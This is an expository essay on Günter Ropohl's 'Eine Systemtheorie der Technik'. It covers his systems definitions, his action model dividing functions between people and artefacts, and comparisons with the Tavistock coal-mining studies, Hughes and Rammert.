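# Günter Ropohl's "Eine Systemtheorie der Technik" and the socio-technical system

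## What is the book, and which ideas does it build on?

The German engineer and philosopher Günter Ropohl (1939–2017) published *Eine Systemtheorie der Technik* ("A Systems Theory of Technology") in 1979. The book is about technology as a whole, and its central idea is the socio-technical system, in which people and artefacts act together as one unit. Ropohl borrowed the term from British research on industrial work and extended it to all technology. Since 1999 the book has been titled *Allgemeine Technologie* ("General Technology"), with the old title as its subtitle.

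Ropohl studied mechanical engineering and philosophy at Stuttgart and earned a doctorate in engineering there in 1970 with a thesis on flexible manufacturing systems. He then turned to philosophy and sociology at Karlsruhe, where he became a professor in 1979. From 1981 to 2004 he taught general technology and the philosophy of technology at Frankfurt.

### The missing general picture

The book addresses the problem that few people know technology from both the engineering and the social side. In *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, a short English account of his theory, Ropohl (1999) complains that hardly anybody, layperson or specialist, has a general understanding of technical society. Engineers tend to ignore the social side of their work, while social scientists know little about technology and are reluctant to deal with artefacts at all. He turned to systems theory to bring the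 two sides together.

In *Allgemeine Technologie*, Ropohl (2011) starts from several problems with technology. Industry leaves plastics and radioactive waste to later generations, and assembly-line work spares workers' bodies but often makes the psychological and social conditions of work worse. Many people believe that technology obeys laws of its own, and schools barely teach the subject. Some of these are failures of practice and others failures of understanding, and he blames the practical ones partly on a lack of theory. He finds no such theory in the existing disciplines, because most sociology suffers from what he calls, after his teacher Hans Linde, "blindness to things", while each branch of engineering studies only its own specialty and misses technology as a whole.

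Ropohl states three decisions he made before beginning the research. He wants a model of technology as a whole, because he thinks nobody can judge the importance of a detailed finding without an overall framework. He assumes that people make their technology themselves, as they make their history, so technical development is not a fate beyond human control. He also believes that science should help solve society's problems. The second decision is important, but the model does not refute the opposing view that technology develops under its own momentum.

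Ropohl mainly promises to describe technology, with explanation as a distant goal. He wants the model to work as a search scheme that covers all possible hypotheses about technology, including those that others have already proposed.

### Three editions

The book began as a habilitation thesis, the second major thesis that German scholars write to qualify for a professorship. The faculty of humanities and social sciences at Karlsruhe accepted the thesis in February 1978, and Ropohl published a revised version in 1979.

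For the second edition, in 1999, Ropohl swapped the title and subtitle. In Germany, "Systemtheorie" had come to stand for the social theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, and Ropohl did not want readers to link his book with what he called "Luhmannism". He also fixed a problem he had suspected from the start. The manuscript had to serve as both a thesis and a textbook, and parts of it worked only as a thesis. He replaced the old second chapter with a case study of the computer and reluctantly moved the mathematics and the philosophy of science into an appendix, because readers had taught him that many people stop reading when they reach a formula.

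When the second edition sold out, its publisher, Hanser, did not want to reprint it. Karlsruhe's university press published the third edition in 2009 and put it online for free, which pleased Ropohl, who regarded knowledge as a public good. An e-book followed in 2011. Ropohl corrected errors and updated some examples and references but did not change the argument, so the open-access text still presents essentially the theory of 1979.

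### What counts as Technik

The German word *Technik* covers more than "technology" does in English, and Ropohl separates three ways of using it.

The broad concept of Technik covers every skilled routine for reaching an end. The sociologist Max Weber used the word this way, and his examples range from the technique of prayer to erotic technique. The narrow concept, which prevails among engineers, covers only machines and devices. Ropohl rejects both as impractical. The broad concept would include all human practice, so it doesn't define a manageable field. The narrow one makes artefacts look detached from the people who build and use them.

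His own middle concept goes back to the economist Friedrich von Gottl-Ottlilienfeld. It includes human action, but only action that has to do with artefacts. Technik in this sense has three parts:

- useful, artificial, material objects, which he calls artefacts or object systems;
- the human actions and institutions in which these objects come into being;
- the human actions in which people use them.

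The definition covers a power station as well as a stone sharpened and used as a hand axe. It also covers software, because programs supply the procedures for using a device. It doesn't cover mental arithmetic, which involves no artefact. The word "useful" excludes works of art, though Ropohl grants that the line between aesthetic and technical objects is sometimes hard to draw.

The word needs this much attention because people switch between its meanings. Suppose a government proposes social policies to deal with the effects of machines, and a critic dismisses this as "technicism", the attempt to solve technical problems by technical means. This objection depends on using "technical" first for machines and then for any purposeful procedure.

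In *Technikbegriffe zwischen Äquivokation und Reflexion*, an essay on rival concepts of Technik, Ropohl (2010) argues that definitions, including his middle concept, are neither true nor false, only more or less useful. His own is a rule for using a word and contains no explanation. The Association of German Engineers (VDI) printed the same three-part wording in 2000. Some philosophers object that such a definition lacks depth and misses the essence of technology, and they like to cite Martin Heidegger's remark that this essence is nothing technical. Ropohl replies that, by the same reasoning, the essence of philosophy would be nothing philosophical. The joke does not show that questions about the meaning of technology are idle, and he doesn't quite claim that. He accepts that several of the classic interpretations, such as Karl Marx's view of technology as the means and result of labour,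 fit some cases, but he denies that any one of them fits all.

Ropohl uses *Technologie* to mean the science of Technik. He follows Johann Beckmann, who introduced the term in 1777 for the study of crafts and factories. In 1806 Beckmann also sketched a "general technology" that would group the procedures of all trades by their purpose and treat the material as secondary. Ropohl revived the name "general technology" for a cross-disciplinary science of how artefacts work, how they arise and how people use them.

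Such a science has to draw on physics, ecology, psychology, ethics, economics, law, history and other fields. Listing their findings side by side would not give a general picture, so Ropohl used general systems theory as a common language for stating them.

### Where the systems theory comes from

Ropohl traces the idea of a system back to Aristotle, who distinguished a whole from a collection by the arrangement of its parts. He then follows the idea through the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Heinrich Lambert to Hegel. He names four roots of the modern theory.

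The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy developed his general systems theory from the 1930s on, in a dispute about the nature of life. One camp wanted to explain organisms by their physical parts, while the other appealed to a vital force. Bertalanffy held that the parts explain the whole once the relations between them are included. Ropohl takes from him the view that the whole is more than the sum of its parts only because of these relations. He also shares Bertalanffy's hope that different sciences could use the same models, because they deal with systems of similar form.

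Ropohl takes the concepts of feedback and information from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in 1948 as the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. Two parts form a feedback loop when each receives the other's output as an input. A device with such a loop can correct itself by its results, as a thermostat does. Wiener also insisted that information is neither mass nor energy, so Ropohl classifies whatever passes through a system as matter, energy or information. For Ropohl, information is what stays the same in a message when its physical form changes, for example from ink to electric current. When all signs are equally frequent, the amount of information in one sign is the binary logarithm of the number of possible signs, so one sign out of eight carries three bits. This formula doesn't measure a sign's meaning, which is fixed by convention,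 or its bearing on what its user does. Ropohl knows that physicists and philosophers have objected to treating information as a basic category, but he sets their objections aside and defends the concept by its usefulness.

The third root is practical problem-solving. During the Second World War, researchers used mathematical models to plan military operations, which gave "operations research" its name. The Rand Corporation, an American research organisation, later developed systems analysis, which also considered factors that nobody could quantify. Systems engineering took shape at Bell Laboratories in the early 1950s, in the planning of large telephone networks. Ropohl takes a lesson from this work more than a method. Practical problems cross the boundaries between university departments, so the people who solve them have to combine knowledge from several fields.

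Finally, the book takes its formal language from modern mathematics. Mathematicians had come to describe structures of every kind by a set of elements and a set of relations over those elements. Bertalanffy still described his systems using calculus, which requires continuously varying quantities. Ropohl thinks sets work better because they can also contain qualities, persons or machines.

These lines of work seem to have arisen independently, though several came together in the 1940s. Ropohl leaves it to historians to find out whether they influenced one another.

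### What a system is

Systems theorists had worked with three different ideas of a system, and Ropohl found no definition in the literature that united them.

The functional concept treats a system as a black box. An observer sees its inputs and outputs, ascribes certain states to it, and asks how the inputs, outputs and states are related. The structural concept describes the system's parts and the relations between them. The hierarchical concept treats every part as a smaller system and the system itself as part of a larger one. Moving down the hierarchy gives a more detailed explanation of the system, while moving up gives a better understanding of what it means in its surroundings.

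Ropohl uses "function" only to describe what something does, whereas in everyday speech the word often means purpose. His example is a car's gearbox, whose function is to convert the speed and torque of the engine into the speed and torque of the driven wheels. Adapting the car to the driver's needs is a purpose, which is set by a person and lies outside the gearbox. Out of all conceivable pairs of input and output values, the function is the set of pairs that actually occur. Ropohl allows one input to have several outputs, so strictly speaking, it is a relation in the mathematical sense.

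The definition that unites the three concepts is an ordered set of four sets. In the notation of the 1999 paper by Ropohl it reads:

S = {A, F, K, P}

- A is the set of attributes: inputs, outputs and states.
- F is the set of functions, which link attributes to one another.
- K is the set of parts.
- P is the set of relations between the parts.

For the gearbox, A would contain the speeds and torques on both sides and the gear engaged, and F the rule that connects them. K would contain the shafts and gearwheels, and P the way they mesh. A and F together give the view from outside, K and P the view from inside. Mathematically, each pair is a set with relations over it, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes outside from inside. Ropohl therefore has to add what he calls a minimal assumption about reality, that every object modelled in this way has an external behaviour and an internal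 construction. The same four sets also express the hierarchy, since any part in K can be written as a system S′ with four sets of its own, and S can itself be a part in the K of a supersystem S⁺. The gearbox, for example, is part of the car, which is part of road traffic.

We learn very little about a system from a list of its components, because so much depends on P. If a system has five parts, and each can either act or not act on each of the others, there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible directed relations, or j × (j − 1) for j parts. Since each relation can be present or absent, the same five parts allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different structures, from no connections at all to a complete network. A sixth part raises the number of possible relations to thirty and the number of structures to more than a billion. This counts only one kind of relation, and only relations between two parts at a time.

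From the definition Ropohl goes on to four basic laws:

1. A system is more than the set of its elements, above all because the relations determine its character.
2. The structure of a system determines its function.
3. Different structures can produce the same function (the principle of equifunctionality).
4. Nobody can describe a system completely on one level of the hierarchy alone (the principle of excluded reductionism).

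"Law" is a strong word for some of these. In the book's appendix, Ropohl derives the statement about the whole and the ban on reductionism directly from his definitions, so no experiment could overturn them, though researchers can use them to decide where to look. The claim that structure determines function has more content, but it holds only if "structure" includes the nature of the parts, since cardboard gearwheels can mesh exactly like steel ones and still be unable to drive a car. Equifunctionality is the most fruitful of the four. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both show the time, and nobody could infer the pendulum from the dial. Where engineers know only one way to perform a function, the principle gives them a reason to look for others. The book's whole account of people and machines depends on this principle, because a person and a machine can be two different structures with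 the same function.

### Systems as models

For Ropohl, a system is a description of a thing, not the thing itself. He writes, "Burkina Faso is not a map, and my computer is not a system." A map of Burkina Faso shows towns and railways but leaves out the people, their houses and their beliefs. A stranger can still find the way with it because it uses the same symbols as every other map. Ropohl thinks systems theory can provide a shared set of symbols like this for all the disciplines that study technology.

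Ropohl follows the philosopher Herbert Stachowiak in holding that every model depicts something, leaves things out, and serves particular users at a particular time for a particular purpose. Strictly speaking, then, only the model is a system. Ropohl still calls machines and organisations systems, but he warns against forgetting that this is shorthand. For instance, a theorist may report that an organisation "separates itself from its environment" when it was the theorist who drew the boundary, and the organisation has many connections across it.

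Ropohl does not regard systems as mere inventions, because he holds that there is a real world and that people who act on models that contradict it will sooner or later fail. The formal scheme cannot supply the facts, so a modeller of technology also needs empirical research and some guiding ideas about how things hang together. Ropohl calls these guiding ideas metaphysical and counts among them his own main thesis, that human and machine enter into a new kind of living unit, a "socio-technical symbiosis". The thesis is therefore not itself a testable hypothesis, and a person who cannot drive a nail with a hammer does not refute it. Ropohl does ask that such an idea be consistent, agree with well-tested theories, and point towards claims that observation can check.

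Critics have raised a related objection to systems theory in general, which is that if anything can be a system, calling something a system conveys no information. Ropohl answers that the content lies in the perspective, since anyone who models a thing as a system commits to giving it an environment, a function and a structure. This is a rather weak defence of the bare concept, because it is hard to think of an object that lacks all three. His better answer is to judge each model by its results. A good model accommodates known connections and reveals others that hold up when checked.

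## How does the model join people and machines into one acting system?

The general concept of a system applies to a government as well as a gearbox, so it contains nothing specific to technology. Ropohl makes it specific with a theory of action, because his concept of Technik includes making and using artefacts. He first treats every acting entity as a system. He then describes artefacts in the same terms, so that in the model they can take over some of the functions of acting.

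### Action as a change of situation

Ropohl takes his concept of action from the philosopher Jürgen von Kempski. To act is to transform one situation into another according to a maxim, a guiding principle that Ropohl treats as a goal. An action system (*Handlungssystem*) is whatever carries out such a transformation, for example a person, a company or a state.

The situation includes the action system itself as well as its environment. Otherwise people who act only on themselves, say by learning a poem, would not be changing a situation. Keeping things as they are also counts as action, because the agent has to counteract whatever would change them. The book's appendix puts this into a formula:

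(ZL, S₁) → S₂, where S₂ should match ZL

ZL is the goal (*Ziel*), S₁ the situation at the start and S₂ the situation at the end. The actor hopes S₂ will match ZL, but the action can fail.

The inputs, states and outputs of an action system consist mainly of matter, energy or information. When Ropohl sows grass in his garden, his output is matter, and when he pedals his bicycle, it is energy. Telling students the date of an exam and asking an assistant to fetch a book are both outputs of information, and engineers would call the second a command. Ropohl sees a danger in this vocabulary, because a computer that doesn't carry out his command is broken, whereas an assistant who doesn't has made a free decision and can give reasons for it. He still treats the two commands as equivalent in function, and his later comparison of people with machines depends on this.

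A goal is an internal state consisting of information about what the agent wants to bring about. An agent can form its own goals or adopt them from outside as commands. The complete function of acting links at least a goal, a further state, an input and an output. For instance, Ropohl wants to explain how technology and society are connected (goal), reads other authors (input), rethinks what he has read (change of state) and hands over a manuscript (output).

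The anthropologist Arnold Gehlen had described action as a circle, which Ropohl redraws as a feedback loop:

1. The agent sets a goal.
2. It plans how to reach the goal.
3. It carries out the plan.
4. It compares the result with the goal, and returns to planning if they don't match.

Two further loops lead back to the goal. After repeated failures, the agent may choose an easier goal, and planning may reveal possibilities that suggest a new one.

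### The three subsystems

Ropohl assigns these steps to three subsystems:

- The goal-setting system produces the goals.
- The information system takes in, processes, stores and passes on information, and communicates with other agents.
- The execution system transforms matter and energy, which includes all physical work.

Every action system has these three parts, whether or not it uses a machine. They are functions of acting, so they don't correspond to "person", "machine" and "organisation".

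Goals pass from the goal-setting system to the information system, but they also depend on what the agent has learned about its surroundings and its options. The information system sends commands to the execution system and receives information about the state of the work. It compares this state with the goal and corrects the commands.

Ropohl divides the information system further into receptors, a processor, a store and effectors. The store contains an internal model of the agent and its surroundings, in which the agent can try out several plans before choosing one. This model also influences what the agent notices. Ropohl built the information system on earlier work in cybernetics, but this work had neglected the material side of action, so he developed the execution system by generalising his own analysis of manufacturing systems. The execution system has parts that take in and give off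 matter and energy, convert energy, hold the material, work on it and guide the movement. When a baker kneads dough, the muscles convert energy, the hands hold and press the dough, and the nervous system guides the hands.

This way of dividing action isn't mathematically necessary. Ropohl postulates a carrier for each function, but a carrier need not be a single organ or department. For example, one receptor block stands for all the human senses.

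### Persons, organisations and societies

The same three subsystems recur at each level of human life. Ropohl gives these illustrations:

| Level | Goal-setting | Information | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | motivation | perception, thought, speech | bodily work |
| Traditional industrial company | top management | middle management | workers |
| Democratic industrial society | government, parliament, parties | administration, courts, media, science, education | industry, crafts, trade, police, army |

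He adds world society as an emerging fourth level.

Ropohl means it literally when he says that organisations and societies act. A company's production goals usually have little to do with its employees' own wishes, and no employee could make the product alone. He writes that states treat one another like gangs of robbers, although they punish such conduct among their own citizens. These examples show that people do things together that nobody could predict from their private aims, but a company may still not have goals in the same sense as a person, because its goals could simply be those its directors pursue in its name.

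Ropohl denies that the middle row of the table defends managers' privileges. Even manual workers process information, and directors depend on what middle managers know. The model also fits a company in which all members share in all three functions and take turns at special tasks. The subsystems then correspond to activities rather than groups of people. A function that doesn't belong to a particular group of people may not need a person.

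### Artefacts in the same terms

An object system (*Sachsystem*) is an artefact described as a system. Ropohl draws it with almost the same diagram he uses for the action system, with matter, energy and information going in and coming out. The main difference is that an object system has no goal-setting system and forms no goals of its own.

A design succeeds when the artefact's function matches the task people set for it. The diagram can also serve as a checklist. Engineers who describe an engine only by the fuel it takes in and the motion it produces leave out the exhaust gases and the noise, which they would find if they went through every kind of output in the diagram.

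Ropohl sorts artefacts into nine classes by their main output (matter, energy or information) and by whether they transform, transport or store it. A factory machine transforms matter, a railway line helps transport it, and a building stores goods and people. Artefacts also form a hierarchy, from materials and single parts through machines to worldwide networks such as the internet.

How the parts are connected affects what the whole can do. Suppose two parts each fail independently once in a hundred cases. If either part can do the job alone, the job fails only once in ten thousand cases. If the job needs both, it fails about once in fifty. Ropohl mistakenly gives the failure rate for this second arrangement as one in a hundred, which is the rate for a single part.

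### The step to the socio-technical system

People divide labour by breaking a task into functions, giving each to a different carrier and coordinating the results. Adam Smith's pin factory is the classic example. Smith suspected that this division led to the invention of machines, since people who concentrate on one operation can more easily think of a device for it. Organisation theorists traditionally assigned functions only to people, but Ropohl also assigns them to artefacts and calls this the socio-technical division of labour.

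To join people and machines into one acting system, Ropohl has to divide work more finely than Smith did. Smith split pin-making into smaller actions, such as drawing, cutting and sharpening the wire, but each of these still involves goals, information and execution. Ropohl separates the functions within a single action, so that an artefact can take over supplying the driving force, guiding the tool or checking the result, one at a time.

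An artefact can perform the same function as a person because of equifunctionality, the principle that different structures can produce the same function. To decide whether a person and an artefact are equivalent, Ropohl generalises a thought experiment by the mathematician Alan Turing. A person is in one closed box and an artefact in another, and an observer gives both the same input. If both return the same output, so the observer can't tell them apart, their functions are equivalent.

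Taken literally, this test is too strict even for arithmetic. Ropohl notes that his computer finishes in seconds a calculation that would take him a month by hand, so an observer could tell the boxes apart by timing them. The functions are equivalent only if the modeller ignores speed. Equivalence therefore depends on which inputs and outputs the modeller chooses to compare.

When people find that an artefact could perform part of an action, they can obtain it and combine with it. The result is a socio-technical system, an action system with both human and technical parts. The appendix defines it as follows:

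GT = (A, FM ∪ FT, KM ∪ KT, P)

As in the general definition of a system, A stands for the attributes and P for the relations between the parts. The functions now consist of human functions (FM) and technical functions (FT), and the parts consist of human parts (KM) and technical parts (KT). The sign ∪ joins two sets into one.

In this model the machine becomes part of the agent, whereas many philosophers had treated it as a means outside the agent. People have to change themselves by joining with a machine before they can use it to change the world.

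Work can be divided between person and machine in many ways. When a potter shapes clay by hand and turns the wheel by foot, the wheel only guides the movement. Historically, artefacts first took over handling materials, then supplying energy, and finally processing information. Some automated machines still need a person to insert and remove the material at the machine's pace. Ropohl calls such work extremely dull and hopes that robots will make it rarer.

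Even one person with one device forms a *socio*-technical system, because other people designed and made the device. The only exception would be a Robinson Crusoe who made all his own tools and had no contact with anyone.

### Why goal-setting stays with people

In his English paper, Ropohl says that technical subsystems can perform a great many functions of acting, "except for the goal-setting function of course", but he gives no reason for this exception.

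In the section on object systems, Ropohl makes goal-setting a human function by definition, since in his model goal-setting systems occur only in human action systems. In the section on the socio-technical division of labour, he only assumes that goal-setting remains a human function "in the last instance", however much computers help to prepare decisions. On that assumption, artefacts make sense only as parts of socio-technical systems.

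The appendix sorts functions into three sets. "Substitution" contains those that both people and technology can perform, "complementation" those that only technology can perform, and "reservation" those that only people can perform. Ropohl doesn't name goal-setting there as a reserved function. He also defines the degree of technisation as the number of functions that artefacts perform divided by the total number of functions. If goal-setting is one of these functions and always stays with people, the degree can't reach 1. But the formulas allow the reserved set to be empty.

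Neither a definition nor a supposition can show that machines are unable to set goals. Ropohl decides about other functions by comparing outputs, but he rules out goal-setting by machines before making any comparison. He also accepts that people often act on goals set by others. He would therefore have to explain what an employee with an assigned goal has that a machine with a programmed goal lacks. One possible answer is that the employee can refuse, like the assistant Ropohl asks to fetch a book, but he doesn't use this argument here.

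### Writing on a computer

Ropohl's main example is the personal computer on which he wrote the book. He doesn't go through every function, but the model suggests the following division:

| Function | User | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | decides what to write and why | – |
| Taking in information | reads sources and the screen | registers keystrokes |
| Processing information | finds the argument and the words | turns keystrokes into letters, arranges lines and footnotes |
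| Storing information | remembers facts and plans | keeps the program and the document |
| Giving out information | chooses the keys to press | displays the text |
| Execution | moves the fingers | converts electrical energy |

The person and the computer both contribute to every function except goal-setting. To get a capital A, for example, the user presses two keys together, and the computer applies the logical operation "and" to the two signals. Ropohl concludes that the person and the computer do the word processing together. A computer in a dealer's storeroom is only "a dead thing", and its function is only a possibility.

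This conclusion applies to word processing, not authorship. Ropohl composed the sentences himself and could have written them with a pen, though a pen is also an artefact made by other people. But he needed the computer to produce finished book pages at his desk, which used to be a typesetter's job.

The example leads Ropohl to ask whether computers can think. In a chapter he wrote for the 1999 edition and kept in 2009, he answers yes, with qualifications. Computers can replace people in intellectual tasks that someone can describe unambiguously, such as arithmetic and even chess, where a computer had beaten the human world champion. But human thinking can be much more complex than the processes in computers of the time. Some computer scientists expected machines to surpass people in everything, while others believed that self-criticism, creativity and the understanding of meaning could never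 be separated from persons. Ropohl leaves this dispute to future developments, but he doesn't want computers ever to become the users of people.

In 2009 Ropohl also called understanding and speaking natural language a very difficult task that nobody had really solved. That judgement is now out of date, because large language models can hold conversations in ordinary language.

### A system that acts or a system of actions

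"Action system" can mean a system that acts or a system made up of actions. Ropohl uses the first meaning, while sociologists in the tradition of Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann use the second. For them the economy, for example, consists of economic actions, whoever performs them. Ropohl accepts that this is formally possible but objects that nobody can find such a system in experience, because every person and organisation mixes economic actions with political, legal and moral ones. He says sociologists who forget this come to believe that the economy, politics and law are unconnected, although they overlap in every real agent.

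Parsons used this abstraction because a single act has psychological, social and cultural aspects, and he thought a science must analyse them separately, much as mechanics considers a body's mass apart from its colour. Luhmann, who later took communications rather than actions as the elements of society, argued that no person belongs entirely to any social system. A customer contributes a payment to the economy, but not their heartbeat or memories. One payment makes others possible, and the economy continues while its participants change. Luhmann placed people in the environment of society, and he thought this left them more freedom than treating them as parts of it.

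Ropohl's choice has a clear advantage for a theory of technology, because a machine can be part of an agent but not part of a system that contains only actions or communications. It works less well for processes that nobody directs. A market price results from many transactions, and often no agent has set it as a goal. Ropohl assigns most of the economy to society's execution system, yet he admits that private companies set their goals largely independently of the state. This makes it hard to see a market society as one agent with one goal-setting system.

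### Work and interaction

Ropohl also wants a single concept of action to cover both technical and social action, which brings him into conflict with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In a 1968 essay on technology and science as ideology, Habermas separated work from interaction. Work follows technical rules based on knowledge of facts, and people who break them fail. Interaction follows shared norms, which are valid because people recognise them as binding, and breaking them brings sanctions. Habermas feared that citizens of a technocratic society would forget this difference, mistake questions about how they want to live for technical problems, and leave them to experts.

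Ropohl traces the split back to Aristotle, who distinguished making things from acting, and to a Greek culture that looked down on craftsmen. He accepts the split as a first approximation but denies that it divides real life into two parts. Where people divide their labour, they can hardly make anything without communicating, and what they make becomes part of other people's lives.

Ropohl's second argument comes from his analysis of goals. A soundproof casing is a means to a quiet dishwasher, which can itself be a means of saving money, because its owner can run it on cheap electricity at night without waking the neighbours. "Means" and "end" are therefore positions in a chain, and the same thing can be both. Ropohl concludes that there is no separate realm of technical means that experts could manage without discussing ends. On this point he largely agrees with Habermas, who also refuses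 to leave questions about ends to experts.

Neither argument removes Habermas's distinction. He classified areas of society by the kind of action that predominates in them, so he could accept that most real activities contain both kinds. A collapsed bridge and a broken promise are still different kinds of failure, even if the same engineer is responsible for both. Ropohl counts norms as goals, along with needs, wishes, interests and values. This lets him describe them all in one model, but makes it harder to see why a norm binds people who don't share the wish behind it.

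## How does it compare with British and American thinking, and how was it received?

Ropohl borrowed the term "socio-technical system" from research at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, whose staff studied work in mines and factories after the Second World War. They used the term for a narrower purpose than he did and supported their claims with measurements.

### The coal-mining studies

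Eric Trist, a founding member of the institute, dates the idea to 1949. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that Britain had just nationalised its coal mines, and productivity was not keeping up with mechanisation. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found small groups of men on a new seam who swapped jobs and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Their output was high and they had few accidents. They had revived a practice from the days before mechanisation, when one small group did the whole job of getting coal.

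Most mechanised mines worked differently. On a "longwall", a coal face of about eighty yards or more, one shift cut under the coal, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and a third moved the conveyor forward. Each man had one task, and supervisors coordinated the work. Trist and Bamforth published a paper on this system in 1951. By then the regional coal board had stopped their research on the new seam and didn't want them to even mention the place. Its managers said that self-managing groups could never work a longwall.

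A later study in Durham showed that they could. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised account of research first published in 1963, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compare two longwalls in neighbouring pits that had the same seam, cutting technology and jobs. On the "conventional" longwall, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" longwall, 41 men worked as a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated jobs and shifts as they saw fit.

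| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Absence (share of possible shifts) | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Working time lost to extra tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Weeks worked before losing a cut | 12 | at least 65 |

Comparing output with estimated potential is the fairest measure, because the composite longwall had thicker coal and better haulage. Its advantage was about a fifth by this measure, compared with a half by raw tonnage. In 1981 Trist gave the gain as 25 percent and called the two faces similar in every respect except work organisation, although they were less alike in the original study.

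The extra tasks explain much of the difference. The men who filled the conveyor concentrated on their own tonnage and left about 11 percent of the coal behind. The next group had to clear it before starting its own job, but didn't object because management paid for the extra work. Only 7 of the 32 percentage points were unavoidable. On the composite longwall, a man who worked carelessly caused problems for his own team.

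Pay and work organisation both differed in this comparison, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers also concede that comparing one longwall of each kind can establish the direction of the result but perhaps not its size. They therefore compared two composite longwalls with the same machines, seam conditions and pay agreement. The men mostly kept to one main task on the first longwall and rotated between tasks on the second. The rotating team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percent more of the available coal. When the work became heavier, its absence rate stayed level while the other team's rose. Pay can't explain these differences, though they are small.

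### Two systems or one

Trist concluded that a given technology leaves people a choice about how to organise their work. His colleague Fred Emery developed this into the principle of joint optimisation. A workplace has a technical system, which obeys the laws of nature, and a social system, whose members have purposes. Neither can produce anything without the other. Optimising one and then adapting the other to it gives a worse result overall, so designers should work on both together. The researchers judged the result by economic performance and job satisfaction.

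Emery also listed what people need from work besides fair pay and security, including variety, a chance to keep learning and making some of their own decisions. In 1976 Norway gave workers a legal right to demand such jobs. Employers were slower to respond. The National Coal Board didn't dispute the Durham findings but had other priorities, and the Norwegian field experiments of the 1960s hardly spread within Norway. Swedish managers and unions took up the approach instead and had between 500 and 1,000 projects under way by 1973.

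Ropohl's concept is wider than the Tavistock one. He applies it to any agent that acts with artefacts, including one person at a desk, while Emery reserved the term for organisations that depend directly on material equipment for their output. The difference is smaller with Trist, who wanted to study whole organisations and societies too, and who counted mass media and buildings among socio-technical phenomena.

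The two approaches also have different aims. Joint optimisation is a rule for redesigning work, whereas Ropohl's model contains no rule for preferring one division of functions to another. His hope that robots will take over dull work is a value judgement of his own.

The coal faces are a good test of the third difference, which concerns structure. The Tavistock researchers saw men and machinery as two systems and asked how well they fitted together. Ropohl has a single acting system, so he would go through the functions of coal-getting and ask who or what performs each. On this analysis the two Durham longwalls look almost the same, because on both, machines cut the coal, men shovelled it and conveyors carried it away. They differed in how the men divided the human functions among themselves, and in whether officials or the team coordinated those functions. Ropohl can record this as a difference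 in the relations between the parts, but his degree of technisation, the share of functions that artefacts perform, would be the same for both. Both structures also performed the same daily cycle, but one did it far better, a difference that the concept of equifunctionality can hide.

Ropohl's version has an advantage when the machinery changes. If a new machine both cuts and loads the coal, a function moves from the social system to the technical one, and the Tavistock researchers have to redefine both systems. In Ropohl's version, the function keeps its place in the action, but a machine now performs it instead of people.

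### Hughes and the electricity networks

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the American historian Thomas Hughes started from cases, following the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain from 1880 to 1930. The large technical systems he describes include companies, banks and laws as well as power stations and cables. Engineers in Berlin and London had access to much the same technology, but Berlin got a few large power stations under an agreement with the city. In London, many local authorities defended their powers, and dozens of small utilities supplied current at different voltages and frequencies.

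Hughes also studied how one lagging part can hold back a whole system. He called such a part a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of the front that has fallen behind. Early direct current was an example, because it was too expensive to send more than a short distance. The search for a remedy helped bring in alternating current. Later, once companies had invested money in the system and engineers had committed their careers to it, it gained a "momentum" that made it hard to redirect.

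Ropohl's model can represent London's local authorities and the missing connections between the city's utilities. Hughes's history explains why those connections were missing, which the model does not. Hughes paid most attention to inventors, managers and financiers, and his concepts fit a power grid better than a hammer. Ropohl can describe a grid and a hammer in the same terms and include the people who use them. He can also ask which other structures could have done the same job, including ones nobody built.

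Grundmann's *Kommunikation und technische Infrastruktur* (1993) compares the research on large technical systems with Luhmann's social theory, because Luhmann's school had covered law, politics, science and the economy but had written almost nothing about technology. Ropohl's theory, by then fourteen years old, does cover it.

### Rammert's distributed action

The Berlin sociologist Werner Rammert wrote the most detailed criticism of the model itself in *Technik als verteilte Aktion* (2002). He regards Ropohl's 1979 model as the first really fundamental theory of socio-technical systems, but doubts that it still suits the most advanced technology. His examples are robots, software agents and aviation.

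Rammert distinguishes three levels of action. At the lowest, a machine tool acts only in the weak sense that it changes something. At the second, a machine could have acted otherwise, like a service robot that plans its own route and changes it when it meets an obstacle. The highest level belongs to software agents whose programmers have given them beliefs, desires and intentions. They can keep a goal or give it up as circumstances change. Rammert thinks it is reasonable to describe these agents in terms of intentions because those terms are written into their programs, although the agents still run on algorithms.

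The relations between machines also change. A bell-pull simply moves a bell, but football-playing robots can cooperate by passing to each other instead of each heading for the goal alone. In a system of many software agents, some take in tasks, others act as brokers and others do the work, and an agent may reject dealings with one that has failed it before. Rammert compares this to negotiation in an organisation.

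Rammert's main example is flying. The airline chooses the route, the co-pilot enters coordinates, air traffic controllers correct the altitude, and over long distances a program flies the aircraft. Rammert concludes that people, machines and programs fly together, rather than the pilot flying while the aircraft only functions, and that each one's share in the action varies with the situation. He also says people can build the same routine into trained behaviour, physical devices or systems of signs such as software. In his concept of distributed action, many units work in parallel and coordinate themselves within a fixed framework, without a captain at the top of a chain of command.

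Rammert places this concept between Ropohl and the French sociologist Bruno Latour, whose actor-network theory treats both humans and non-humans as "actants". Latour counts anything that can be the subject of a sentence as an actant, and Rammert objects that this erases the differences between what a pilot, an autopilot and a door do. He also thinks Latour describes how actants are tied into a network but neglects the interactions that create and change those ties.

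Rammert argues that Ropohl's model adds subsystems together when it should show how they interact. This criticism is right about the formula for the socio-technical system, which only combines the human functions with the technical ones. Flying from Frankfurt to Rome belongs to neither set, because neither a pilot nor an aircraft can do it alone. The criticism is less fair to the rest of the theory, which gives much weight to the relations between the parts.

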